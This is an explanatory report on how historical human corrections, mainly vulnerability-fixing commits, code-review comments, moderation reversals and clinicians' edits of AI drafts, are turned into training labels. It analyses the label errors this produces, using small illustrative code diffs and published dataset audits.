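# Past human corrections as ground truth for how AI models should behave

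## How a past correction becomes a training label

A correction log is a stored history of the changes people made to things they judged faulty. Software projects keep the repairs programmers made to their code, social media platforms keep the decisions they later reversed, and companies that sell AI writing tools keep the drafts their users rewrote. To use these logs for machine learning, AI developers and researchers derive a label from each entry. A label is an answer attached to an example, such as "vulnerable" or "safe" for a piece of code. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels, and people can grade a finished model by comparing its answers with labels of the same kind.

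A programmer who fixed a bug in 2016 was trying to make the program work. Someone else later derives a label from the fix by interpreting it as a judgement that the earlier version was wrong and the later version was right. This interpretation requires several separate assumptions about why the programmer made the change and how well they made it.

### What a correction record holds

Each entry in a correction log, called a correction record, contains the version before the change, the version after it, the context, and usually the date and the name of the person who made the change. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) reduce the record to three symbols: a context *x*, an AI system's response *y*, and the user's edited version *y′*. They had writing and coding assistants in mind, but the notation fits other logs. In a code repair, *y*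 is the old code and *y′* is the new code, and in a reversed moderation decision, *y* is the decision to remove a post and *y′* is the decision to restore it.

Security patches are the most heavily mined of these logs. Programmers keep their code in a repository and save changes to it as commits, each with a message describing the changes. The glossary of Git, a widely used version-control program, defines a commit as a snapshot of the whole project, stored with its author, its date and a pointer to the previous snapshot. Git compares two snapshots to compute the diff, the lines removed and added, but the reason for the change is recorded only if the programmer wrote it down.

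Researchers find the commits that repaired security flaws by starting from the CVE catalogue, a public list with one record for each known vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page defines a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from an exploitable weakness, that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) review the links in each record and tag them by type. A link tagged "Patch" often leads to a commit. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) used these links to build the VulSpot dataset in *Beyond the Diff*. They downloaded 404,454 CVE records and found 30,773 whose patch links led to a commit on the code-hosting site GitHub or on the Linux kernel's own server. A commit labelled this way as repairing a security flaw is called a vulnerability-fixing commit.

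Code review produces a second log of corrections. Google's book on software engineering defines code review as a process in which someone other than the author examines the code, often before it enters the codebase. On GitHub this usually happens in a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes, where reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises them. Datasets use different parts of these threads. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used dataset for training models to write review comments. Its training portion has 117,739 pairs, each consisting of a diff and the comment a reviewer wrote on it. In other datasets, which *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) groups under code revision, the model receives the comment and the old code and must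 produce the revised code.

Platforms create a third log when they reverse their own moderation decisions. According to Meta's *Appealed content* page, when Facebook or Instagram removes a post, Meta notifies the person who posted it, and that person appeals by asking for another review. If the second reviewer disagrees with the removal, another reviewer decides. Meta's *Restored content* page adds that when the company wrongly removes many copies of the same post, one appeal is enough to restore them all. A single appeal can therefore produce many records, including records for posts that were never appealed individually.

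The newest kind of log consists of users' edits to AI output. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studies software that drafts a medical note from a recorded consultation. The clinician corrects the draft before signing it. The collection covers 30,000 patient encounters across more than 50 specialties. Chat logs can contain less information, because a user may answer a bad response with only a complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a bare yes or no, gets a full sentence, and repeats the instruction. This log contains the response *y* and the user's objection to it, but no *y′*, because the user never wrote a better answer.

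### Four inferences

Suppose an online shop lets customers read their invoices, and a programmer commits the following change with the message "Fix invoice access". The programmer replaced the lines that begin with a minus sign with those that begin with a plus sign.

```
 def get_invoice(user, number):
-    row = db.find(number)
-    return row.as_text()
+    invoice = db.find(number, owner=user)
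+    return invoice.as_text()

 def delete_invoice(user, number):
     db.delete(number)
```

The old `get_invoice` function returned any invoice to any customer who typed in its number. The new one searches only the customer's own invoices. The programmer also renamed `row` to `invoice` and did not change the function below, `delete_invoice`. A CVE record links to the commit. A dataset builder can now produce labels by making four inferences.

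| Inference | Label in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| The earlier version was wrong | Old `get_invoice`: vulnerable |
| The later version is right | New `get_invoice`: safe |
| The whole difference between them is the correction | Both removed lines: location of the flaw |
| Whatever nobody corrected was acceptable | `delete_invoice`: safe |

According to Ouchebara and Dupont, the builders of most real-world vulnerability datasets find the commit that fixed a vulnerability, label each function it changed as vulnerable before the commit and safe after it, and mark the lines it deleted or modified as the vulnerable ones.

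In the invoice example, the label on the old function is correct, but whether the new function is "safe" depends on code that the diff does not show. If the database library ignores an empty `owner`, a visitor who has not logged in can still read every invoice. Only the first of the two lines marked as the flaw was wrong. The second changed only because of the new variable name. `delete_invoice` lets any customer delete anyone's invoice because it lacks the same ownership check as the old `get_invoice`. Yet `delete_invoice` and the old `get_invoice` have opposite labels in the dataset, so a model that uses both is trained on contradictory labels for the same mistake.

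Unlike the other three inferences, the one about uncorrected material has no record to support it. Croft, Xie and Babar (2021), in *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, a review of 61 studies, point out that researchers have no source of labels for the non-vulnerable class and call code clean if nobody has reported it. They suggest that "unlabeled" would be a better name. In the full C/C++ version of VulSpot, 93% of the safe examples are functions that the fix did not change, and Ouchebara and Dupont warn that these are "only assumed safe". *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) treats whole commits the same way. Its dataset covers the history of the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg, and it labels commits with no known link to a vulnerability as neutral because nothing better is available without perfect security testing.

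The same inference appears wherever people could have objected and did not. Misra and colleagues treat a response that the user left alone as an "empty edit", where *y′* equals *y* and the edit cost is zero. But a clinician who signed a draft unread would leave the same record as one who checked every line. In moderation, timing also matters. The EU's Digital Services Act allows six months for complaints, so a removal that looks uncontested in March may be reversed by August.

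### What builders do with the labels

The simplest use of a correction is as a label for training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The invoice commit provides one function marked vulnerable and at least two marked safe. A second use is to treat the corrected version as text to imitate. The model receives the old code and a description of the problem, and learns to reproduce what the programmer wrote.

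Builders can also make a preference pair, two responses to the same input with one marked as better. The edited response *y′* then only has to be better than the original *y*, whereas imitation requires *y′* to be good. Misra and colleagues note that when a user only partially improves a response, imitating *y′* teaches a mediocre answer, but the preference for *y′* over *y* may still be correct. The preference label is wrong if the edit made the response worse.

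In reinforcement learning, the past correction is used to compute a reward, the number that training pushes the model to raise. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave a model a bug report and the surrounding code, then rewarded it according to how closely its patch resembled the one the project had merged. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a similar reward, comparing the model's work with a human-written "golden patch". A model that repaired the invoice function by another sound method, such as checking the owner after the search, would score lower because its patch differed from the human one. Tests avoid this problem when the code can run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends tests as the main reward for program repair, with similarity as the fallback for security repairs that nobody can execute. When users edit AI drafts, the reward can also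 be based on how little they had to rewrite.

The last use of a past correction is to grade models. A benchmark builder gives a model the code from before the repair and judges the result against the historical fix, called the gold patch, or by tests associated with it. Wei and colleagues evaluated their model on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from real GitHub projects. A single record can serve several of these purposes, so one mistaken inference can enter the training data, the reward and the benchmark at once.

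### Why correction logs are attractive

Past corrections are available in larger quantities than anyone could commission to train a model. For *SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues processed 4.6 million repositories and assembled 24 million merged pull requests. About 11 million remained after they filtered out automated updates, empty changes and similar unusable data.

Expert labelling is slow. Croft and colleagues cite an estimate that a security reviewer covers about 500 lines of code an hour. At that rate, a program of one million lines would take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. They also mention a research team that spent 600 hours curating one dataset by hand. Hand-curated datasets also tend to be small. Ouchebara and Dupont describe one of 1,606 functions as enough to evaluate a model but not to train one. Their own pipeline yields 503,332 functions and runs again every month without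 anyone reading the code.

Builders also have a reason to expect corrections of decent quality. Misra and colleagues contrast users, who edit a draft because they need the result, with hired annotators, who compare pairs of responses for pay and whose work typically needs checking. A doctor who signs a medical note, for example, is responsible for what it says. The argument has some force, but only for problems that matter to the person's own purpose. People stop editing when the text is good enough for them, and a programmer fixing an urgent security hole has little reason to inspect the function next to it.

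### Correct by whose standard

A correction shows that the corrector preferred the later version, given what they knew and the rules at the time. That version can still be wrong, even when everyone involved works carefully.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, calls moderation decisions "wrong" or "correct" relative to the platform's own policy, held fixed, and says that the words do not denote any external or normative truth. If a platform's rules forbid quoting a slur even to condemn it, a reviewer who upholds the removal of such a quotation is correct in this sense, whatever one thinks of the rule. A decision may also be reversed because circumstances have changed. Meta restores posts it removed for containing a malicious link once the link is no longer harmful, and notes that this does not necessarily mean the removal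 was a mistake.

Clinicians' edits more often cause problems because they draw on information the model lacked. For example, a doctor may add a laboratory result that arrived after the software wrote its draft. The addition is accurate and belongs in the note, but Jeong and colleagues warn that training on such edits risks teaching a model to make up plausible results. Other edits reflect personal habit, such as a preference for bullet points over paragraphs, and may not suit another doctor. The same edit can therefore be a good label for a product that serves one particular user and a bad one for a product that serves many.

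The choice of standard also determines what counts as an error in the data. Label noise is disagreement between the recorded label and the truth. It is random if it is unrelated to the example's content, as when someone pastes the wrong commit number into a vulnerability record. It is systematic if it follows a pattern, as when the shop's programmers always check who may read a document but never who may delete one. Random errors tend to cancel out as examples accumulate, provided they are not too frequent, but collecting more data from the same source only repeats systematic errors.

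Systematic noise is also harder to detect from the log alone. Agarwal and colleagues consider a platform whose automated system, appeal reviewers and auditors all misread a policy in the same way. Wrongful removals then survive appeal and pass the audit, and the audit's margin of error doesn't reveal the problem because it measures only sampling error. In code review, systematic noise may come from ordinary reviewing. Reviewers ask questions, acknowledge changes and refer to code outside the diff. Centellas-Claros and colleagues regard these comments as legitimate parts of reviewing but poor examples for a model that sees only the diff. They argue that a model trained on comments that rely on other information would learn to guess at a review rather than infer one from the code.

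## Whether a recorded fix is a fix, and what was never fixed

A dataset builder can label the old `get_invoice` as vulnerable only after establishing that the commit that changed it was a security fix. Git doesn't record which commits are security fixes, so the builder has to infer this from the commit message and the code, or find it in an outside source. The builder will mislabel sound code as faulty if the chosen commit repaired nothing, and will mislabel faulty code as sound after overlooking a repair or when nobody has made one yet.

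### Three ways of finding fixes

Many builders search commit messages for words such as "fix" or "error". The search is easy to run on any project, but programmers also use these words for other things. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019) re-examined a study that had found bug fixes this way to compare programming languages. Three professional developers judged 400 commits from 20 projects; half of the commits had been labelled as fixes. By majority vote, 36% of the supposed fixes were not fixes, and 11% of the other commits were fixes that the search had missed. For example, the search had matched the "fix" in "infix operators" and the "Error" in the name of a new file. A follow-up, *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), lists the 71 rejected commits and disagrees with the developers about six of them. Counting those six as fixes would lower the error rate only to 33%.

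A stricter search does much better. Tufano et al. (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, accepted a message only if it contained "fix" or "solve" and also "bug", "issue", "problem" or "error". They found about 10 million commits. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 384 and judged 97.6% to be bug fixes. The rule excludes "Infix operators", but it also excludes "Fix invoice access", the message in the shop example. The check did not measure how many fixes the rule excluded.

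Bug trackers, the databases where people report problems with a program, have caused similar errors. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs had led to something other than a bug fix, such as a new feature or updated documentation. On average, 39% of the files that researchers would have marked as defective had never had a bug. These figures are old and concern ordinary bugs, but they showed early on that a category chosen to organise programmers' work is a poor substitute for a judgement about the code.

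Security researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by following links to patches from CVE records and security advisories, the public notices that warn users about a flaw. Somebody has already judged these flaws to be security problems and identified the repairs. But *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating attacks from published patches, found a link to a GitHub patch in only about 9% of CVE records.

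Builders who want more fixes than these links provide can use an automated detector, a program that examines changed code and estimates whether the change repaired a flaw. In principle, it can find fixes that have neither a CVE nor an informative message. But if the detector is a trained model, its developers needed labelled fixes to train it, and those usually have to come from messages or advisories.

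### An audit of the labels

Datasets built in these different ways circulate side by side, and researchers often combine them. Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, merged 20 of them, removing duplicates and commits with contradictory labels. They arranged the result into four collections of increasing size:

- 35,399 commits in the languages C and C++, where every fix has a CVE;
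- 88,687 commits in C and C++, which add fixes found through advisories and similar sources;
- 96,021 commits in C and C++, which add fixes found by automated tools;
- 183,106 commits in all languages.

They used these collections to train 270 models to recognise commits that fix vulnerabilities. The models had between 125 million and 80 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

They also drew 200 of the 88,687 commits to check how reliable the labels were. The sample had equal numbers of benign commits (those labelled as not fixing a vulnerability), fixes with a CVE and fixes without one. Two security experts judged every commit independently, and a third settled their 11 disagreements. The strict definition required a fix to address a recognisable security problem that an attacker could plausibly exploit in that program, while a broader definition required only that the problem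 be recognisable.

| Label in the dataset | Share of the 88,687 commits | Correct, strict definition | Correct, broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix with a CVE | 13.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Fix without a CVE | 19.5% | 28.8% | 66.7% |
| Benign | 67.6% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Loose and colleagues calculate that 79.8% of all labels in this collection are correct on the strict definition. The figure is that high mainly because two thirds of the commits are benign. The "fix" labels are much less accurate. Of every 100 commits, 32.5 are labelled "fix". Of these, 13.0 have a CVE, and 11.8 of those are correctly labelled (13.0 × 0.911). The other 19.5 have no CVE, and 5.6 of those are correctly labelled (19.5 × 0.288). That makes 17.4 correct labels out of 32.5, or about 54%. On the broader definition, the share rises to 76%.

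The estimate is rough because each group has only about 67 commits. From sampling error alone, the true figure for fixes without a CVE could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%, which would put the overall share of correct fix labels between 47% and 60%. Even at 60%, two in five commits labelled as fixes would be something else.

One of the mislabelled commits comes from Varnish Cache, a program that speeds up websites. A programmer corrected a command that was meant to clear an area of memory but cleared too little of it. Varnish overwrites that memory before every use, so attackers couldn't have exploited the mistake. The programmer was right to fix it, and the label is wrong only because it calls the mistake a vulnerability.

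How much this matters depends on the use. It matters little if an automatic updater installs a harmless improvement, but an alert to a security team should concern a flaw somebody can exploit. Loose and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which definition their labels follow. They recommend evaluating models on fixes with a CVE, although these over-represent publicised flaws in large, well-audited programs.

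### Models that learn the labelling rule

A model trained to find fixes can read the commit message, the code or both. Loose and colleagues compared these options with CodeBERT, a small language model for code. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses fixes or flags commits that aren't fixes. CodeBERT scored 0.88 with both, 0.86 with the message alone and 0.64 with the code alone, so adding the code to the message raised the score by just 0.02.

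Some of that success is legitimate, because a programmer who writes "fix buffer overflow" usually knows what the change was for. But in several of the 20 datasets, the fixes were selected by searching commit messages for keywords or CVE numbers. A model that reads the messages can score well on such data by learning the search terms. If the search wrongly counted "better error messages" as a fix, the model is scored as correct for making the same mistake. Testing the model on commits held out of training does not expose the problem, because the same search labelled those commits too.

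Removing the commit messages gives a more reliable test if the model has not already seen the project. When Loose and colleagues kept all commits from related projects together in either the training or the test data, the code-only F1 scores fell by 16% to 28%. They then limited false alarms to at most 0.5% of benign commits, and every model they had trained on code alone missed at least 80% of the fixes.

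Bad labels explain part of this failure. The researchers inspected their largest model's errors and found that, in the 88,687-commit collection, most of the commits it had supposedly missed were labelled as fixes but were not fixes. In the collection restricted to CVEs, missing information was the more common cause, and the diff alone lacked the decisive evidence in 54% of the misses. Newer general-purpose models are hard to test on past commits. Given only a diff and no web access, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly replied with the correct CVE number or commit identifier, which suggests that it had memorised the case.

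Even a 0.5% limit on false alarms lets in many wrong labels, because fixes are rare in ordinary repositories. Suppose a builder runs a detector on 100,000 commits, of which 2%, or 2,000, fix a vulnerability. If the detector finds 20% of them, the best that the results above allow, it correctly labels 400 commits as fixes. It also wrongly labels 0.5% of the other 98,000, or 490 commits. Fewer than half of the 890 commits labeled as fixes are real fixes, and 1,600 real fixes stay among the benign commits.

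The same detector would look excellent on a typical research collection, where about 32% of commits are labelled as fixes. If the collection's labels were right, the detector would find 6,400 fixes per 100,000 commits and raise 340 false alarms, so 95% of the commits it flagged would be fixes. A builder who relied on that figure when labelling a new repository would badly overestimate the accuracy of the new labels.

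### Fixes nobody announced

Programmers often have good reason to hide a security fix. Anyone can read the commits of an open-source project, so attackers can learn of a flaw from the commit message before users have installed the repair. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, note that guidelines for disclosing vulnerabilities recommend not mentioning the vulnerability in the commit. They examined 832 CVEs in Maven, a large collection of reusable Java software, and classified 361 of the fixes (43.4%) as silent, meaning they contained no vulnerability-related information.

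Leaving out secretive projects would not solve the problem. Of the 257 projects that Hasan and colleagues studied, 51 fixed some vulnerabilities silently and others openly, and these 51 accounted for 59% of the CVEs.

All of these silent fixes eventually received a CVE, so a dataset builder who follows links can find them later. But Loose and colleagues cite earlier research in which advisories appeared a median of 25 days after the patch, and a dataset assembled during that gap will contain the fix as a benign commit. Other fixes never get a CVE of their own. Mozilla explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026) that it groups the flaws it finds internally, so a single CVE can cover 154 bugs, and that some other browser makers create no CVEs for such flaws. Whether a fix appears in the CVE catalogue therefore depends partly on who found the flaw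 and on the company's reporting policy.

Flaws that developers know about can also be missing because they have not been fixed yet. Croft and colleagues point out in their 2021 review that these vulnerabilities count as clean code.

### Faults nobody had found

Unknown vulnerabilities are harder to count, but researchers can estimate their number in hindsight. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, did this for 22 consecutive releases of Firefox. They first collected the vulnerabilities Mozilla publicly reported for each release. Then they searched earlier releases for vulnerabilities reported in later ones. If an old file still contained every line that the later fix had deleted or changed, they counted it as having a latent vulnerability, one that was present but undetected. To find silent fixes, they searched Mozilla's bug reports for security terms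 and checked the matches by hand.

Across the 22 releases, they counted 443 reported vulnerabilities, 474 silently fixed ones and 1,341 latent ones. A flaw that persists through several releases can count once in each. This suits the purpose, because a builder labeling any of those releases would mislabel the file containing the flaw. For every vulnerability a builder could have known about at the time, there were about three that nobody had yet detected and one that Mozilla had fixed without an advisory.

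The true ratio was higher still, because the method could not trace fixes that only added lines, such as a missing check, or count flaws that nobody had found by the time of the study. Four years later, Mozilla showed how many such undiscovered flaws could remain. Using AI models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 previously unknown security bugs for a single release, Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them as high severity. Its published examples include one bug that had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. Mozilla had shipped roughly 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, and in April 2026 it shipped 423.

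Mozilla found more vulnerabilities because it had started to search the code more thoroughly, not because the code had suddenly become worse. Files that any dataset from 2025 would have labelled safe turned out to be vulnerable.

### Learning from faults and unknowns

Since nobody has confirmed that the remaining code is sound, a researcher can stop treating it as a class of safe examples. Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that the data consist of some known positives (here, faulty code) and a mass of examples that may be either faulty or sound. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how a model trained on such data can still estimate the chance that a given example is faulty. For a piece of code *x*:

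P(labelled | *x*) = *c* · P(faulty | *x*)

The left side is the probability that *x* has a "faulty" label, which an ordinary classifier can learn from the dataset. P(faulty | *x*) is the probability that *x* really is faulty. The constant *c* is the share of faulty code that somebody has found and labelled.

Code is labelled only if it is faulty and somebody finds the fault, so P(labelled | *x*) equals P(faulty | *x*) multiplied by the chance that somebody finds the fault. If that chance is the same for all faulty code, it is a constant, *c*, and the researcher can divide the classifier's output by *c* to estimate P(faulty | *x*). In the Firefox study, 443 of the 2,258 known vulnerabilities had been reported in time, so *c* was at most about 0.2. A file with a predicted 10% chance of being labelled would then have at least a 50% chance of being faulty.

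The first step assumes that nobody ever labels sound code as faulty, which the audit by Loose and colleagues contradicts, especially for fixes without a CVE. The second assumes that people find faults completely at random, but in a real project people choose where to look. Elkan and Noto tested their method on simulated data that met this assumption. They had labelled a random 20% of the positives, and the method estimated *c* as 0.193.

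Suppose 10% of the files in a program's networking code are faulty, and so are 10% of the files in its printing code. Security researchers keep probing the networking code and have found half of its faulty files. Few people examine the printing code, and they have found only one in twenty of its faulty files. The dataset then labels 5% of the networking files and 0.5% of the printing files as faulty. A model trained on it will rate networking files as ten times as risky, although the real risk is equal. Dividing every score by the same *c* does not change that ratio.

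Severity has a similar effect, because people are more likely to notice and report a flaw that does obvious damage. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that a patient's record contains a diagnosis only if she went to a doctor, which depends on how bad her symptoms were and on her social and economic circumstances. Which moderation decisions get reversed also depends on who appeals.

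A builder cannot assume that severe faults are always over-represented, because gaps in record-keeping can also leave them out. In *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010), Nguyen, Adams and Hassan described earlier research in which the most severe bugs were the least likely to have a recorded link to the code that fixed them, while bugs fixed by experienced developers were more likely to have one. They repeated the analysis on IBM's Jazz project, where developers had to link each change to an issue, and found the experience bias but not the severity bias.

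The Firefox data also show that people did not find faults at random. Latent buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, stayed hidden for an average of 209 days, compared with 26 days for failures to check input. Undetected and silently fixed flaws were unusually common in the folders for media and for communication between the browser's processes. Several of the bugs Mozilla published in 2026 involve exploiting that communication. Mozilla says bugs that let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox are notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing, its long-standing method of feeding a program unusual inputs until it fails. A model trained on the older reports would have learned to rate such code as safer than it was.

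Bekker and colleagues replace the constant *c* with a function *e*(*x*), the chance that people find and label a fault in code like *x*. If *e*(*x*) is 0.05, each known faulty example stands for about twenty, nineteen of them unlabelled, and training can weight it accordingly. But *e*(*x*) is hard to learn. When a kind of code has few labels, it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether it has few faults or few people looking for them. Bekker and colleagues get around this by assuming that detection depends on fewer features than faultiness does. For example, a researcher might assume that detection depends only on the folder and the type of flaw. The researcher has to base that assumption on knowledge of how people search the code.

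Croft and colleagues tried several simpler corrections on Firefox and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen vulnerable file above a randomly chosen clean one. A model that treated all unlabelled files as safe reached 0.704. The most successful correction treated only the unlabelled files least similar to known vulnerable ones as safe, then used them to relabel the rest. It reached 0.773. A model given the silent and latent vulnerabilities that the researchers had traced by hand reached 0.886. The correction made up a little over a third of the difference, and it was no better than the uncorrected model at detecting that hidden faults were concentrated in particular folders and types of flaw.

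## Which part of a change is the correction

A builder who has found a commit that really repaired a security flaw still has to work out which of the changed lines repaired it. In the invoice example, the programmer replaced two lines, but only one had been wrong. Researchers call a commit that mixes a fix with unrelated changes a tangled change.

### Why programmers mix fixes with other work

A Git commit can contain unrelated changes. A programmer fixing a bug may also correct a misleading name or an outdated comment in the same file, because that is quicker than preparing a second commit. The commit may also include a half-finished feature from that file.

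Some mixing of corrections with other edits is good practice. A new test shows that the fault is gone and warns if it returns, and the documentation has to change if the program now behaves differently. Sometimes the programmer also has to refactor the code (restructure it without changing what it does) to make a sensible place for the missing check.

A commit can also contain only part of a correction. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that programmers sometimes spread a fix over several commits.

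### Sorting the lines by hand

*A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of a typical fix is the repair itself. The study used bugs and fixes that researchers had already checked by hand. Volunteers, mostly researchers, then classified every changed line in 3,498 commits from 28 Java projects. Four people labelled each line independently, and a label counted only if at least three agreed. In the table, "production code" means the program itself, without its tests and examples.

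| What the line changed | All 289,904 lines | 144,863 lines of production code |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Spacing only | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreement, with at least one vote for "repaired the bug" | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| No agreement, with no such vote | 6.0% | 3.1% |

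The paper's abstract estimates that 17% to 32% of all changes in a bug-fixing commit repair the bug, or 66% to 87% of the changes to production code, and that about 11% of lines are disputed. The body of the paper gives slightly different figures: 22% to 38%, 69% to 93%, and 8.9%. Both ranges for production code are well above the 49.2% in the table because they describe a typical commit, while the table pools changed production lines from all commits, and commits full of other changes lower that share. In the median commit, 75% of the changed production lines repaired the bug.

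Herbold and colleagues found far more disagreement among volunteers over how to label lines than accidental mistakes would cause. They estimated that a volunteer picked the wrong label by accident about 9% of the time in production code. The most common split was two votes for "repaired the bug" against two for "refactoring".

Some of these lines have no obvious right answer. Suppose a program crashes when it sends a page to a printer that isn't connected. One programmer might repair it like this:

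```
-printer.send(page)
+if printer is not None:
+    printer.send(page)
```

Another might write:

```
+if printer is None:
+    return
 printer.send(page)
```

Both repairs prevent the crash, but only the first diff marks an old line as removed, and only because the programmer indented `printer.send(page)`. Anyone who labels removed lines as faulty will therefore get one faulty line from the first repair and none from the second. It is also debatable whether the fault was the call to the printer or the missing check.

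Repairs like the second are common in security data. In VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont found that 5,194 of 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions (32.6%) had fixes that only added code. The diff marked no line of the old version for 4,248 of these and the wrong lines for the other 946, often lines that the programmer had only indented. Leaving such functions out would skew a dataset against common flaws. For example, 42.3% of the memory leaks had fixes that only added code, typically the missing instruction to release the memory. Ouchebara and Dupont instead look for an existing statement that uses the same variables as the added code. This gives a location for 99.3% of the functions that had none, although nobody has yet checked by hand how often the location is right.

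### Why the estimate runs from 3% to 47%

Herbold and colleagues conclude that unless somebody sorts the data by hand, 3% to 47% of the bugs in it are noisy, meaning they have at least one harmful extra change. The range is wide partly because it covers several uses of the data.

| Use of the records | Bugs with harmful extra changes |
|---|---|
| Training or testing a model that repairs bugs | 12% to 35% |
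| Finding the file that contains a reported bug | 9% to 23% |
| Predicting defects, counting errors about what was fixed | 3% to 23% |
| Predicting defects, also counting errors about which commit caused the bug | 8% to 47% |

A model that repairs bugs should learn only the repair, so any refactoring or unrelated improvement in production code makes its training data worse. Data for finding the faulty file is still correct if at least one changed line in the file repaired the bug. Unrelated changes affect defect prediction the most, because researchers also trace each line changed in the fix back to the commit that introduced it. They then label that commit as the source of the bug, even if the line had nothing to do with it.

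The rest of the spread comes from uncertainty. The lower figures assume that every disputed line was part of the bug fix and that software recognises every refactoring, while the higher ones assume that no disputed line was part of the fix and that software recognises no refactorings. The lower figures look too optimistic, since the volunteers judged that 21.6% of the lines an automatic detector had marked as refactoring were part of the bug fix.

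### Every changed function counts as vulnerable

Tangling also undermines the usual rule that every function changed by a security fix was vulnerable beforehand. Suppose the online shop's program copies customers' names into a fixed block of memory without checking that they fit. A programmer repairs the copying function and changes four others in the same commit.

| Function | What the programmer changed | Was the old version faulty? |
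|---|---|---|
| `copy_name` | Added a check on the name's length | Yes |
| `print_label` | Now tells `copy_name` how big the block is | No |
| `print_invoice` | Now tells `copy_name` how big the block is | No |
| `format_date` | Moved to another file, otherwise unchanged | No |
| `log_order` | Removed an unused variable | No |

The rule labels the five old versions "vulnerable" and the five new ones "safe". Only one of the five "vulnerable" labels is correct. `format_date` gets both labels even though its text is identical in the two versions. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found many such contradictions in three widely used datasets. When comments and spacing are ignored, 2,707 of the 25,807 distinct functions labelled "vulnerable" were also labelled "safe", most of them in a different dataset.

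Messy commits also count for more than tidy ones because each contributes more labels. Suppose 80 of 100 fixes change only the faulty function, while the other 20 resemble the one above. The tidy commits yield 80 "vulnerable" labels, all correct, and the messy ones yield 100, of which 20 are correct. Only 100 of the 180 labels (56%) are then correct, even though 80% of the commits are tidy. DiverseVul, a large dataset, averages 2.5 functions labelled vulnerable per commit.

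Zhang and Chen describe a real commit of this kind in Zstandard, a data-compression program. The programmer changed four functions, and the dataset Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable. Only one change altered what the program does, while the other three added debugging messages. When Zhang and Chen ran the old version with a specially prepared input, `ZSTD_buildCTable` wrote one byte past the end of a block of memory. Adding the missing check to that function prevented the out-of-bounds write. One of the other functions called the faulty one, and the remaining two were not involved in the failure.

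### Audits and their definitions

Three teams have read samples of functions labelled vulnerable and judged how many labels were correct. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked Big-Vul, whose builders followed patch links from CVE records, and Devign, whose builders searched commit messages for keywords and then reviewed the commits by hand. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, checked their new dataset and a pooled sample from three older ones, including Big-Vul and CVEfixes. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul.

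| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 54% of 70 correct | 25% of about 32 | 39% of 100 |
| Devign | 80% of 70 | not checked | 47% of 100 |
| CVEfixes | not checked | 52% of about 29 | not checked |
| DiverseVul | not checked | 60% of 50 | 65% of 100 |

The pooled sample had only 50 functions, some of which belonged to more than one dataset. The published percentages imply the counts of 32 and 29. With 32 functions, sampling error alone could put the true figure for Big-Vul anywhere from 13% to 42%.

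However, sampling does not explain why Croft's and Risse's teams disagree about Big-Vul. According to Zhang and Chen, all 70 functions that Croft's team read were among the 100 that Risse's team read. The two teams gave the same verdict on 77% of the shared functions, compared with the 49% expected by chance.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each team defined a correct label. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were functionally relevant to the reported vulnerability. They did not check whether an attacker could exploit it, and they counted unclear cases as correct, such as a function that calls the faulty one. Risse and colleagues required the function to be the source of a security flaw. If the missing check could have gone in either a function or its caller, they counted only the function being called. Chen and colleagues were stricter still and rejected a label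 if the flaw was spread across several functions.

For the shop's commit, Risse's team would accept only the label on `copy_name`. Croft's team might also accept `print_label` and `print_invoice` as unclear cases, which would raise the score from one in five to three in five.

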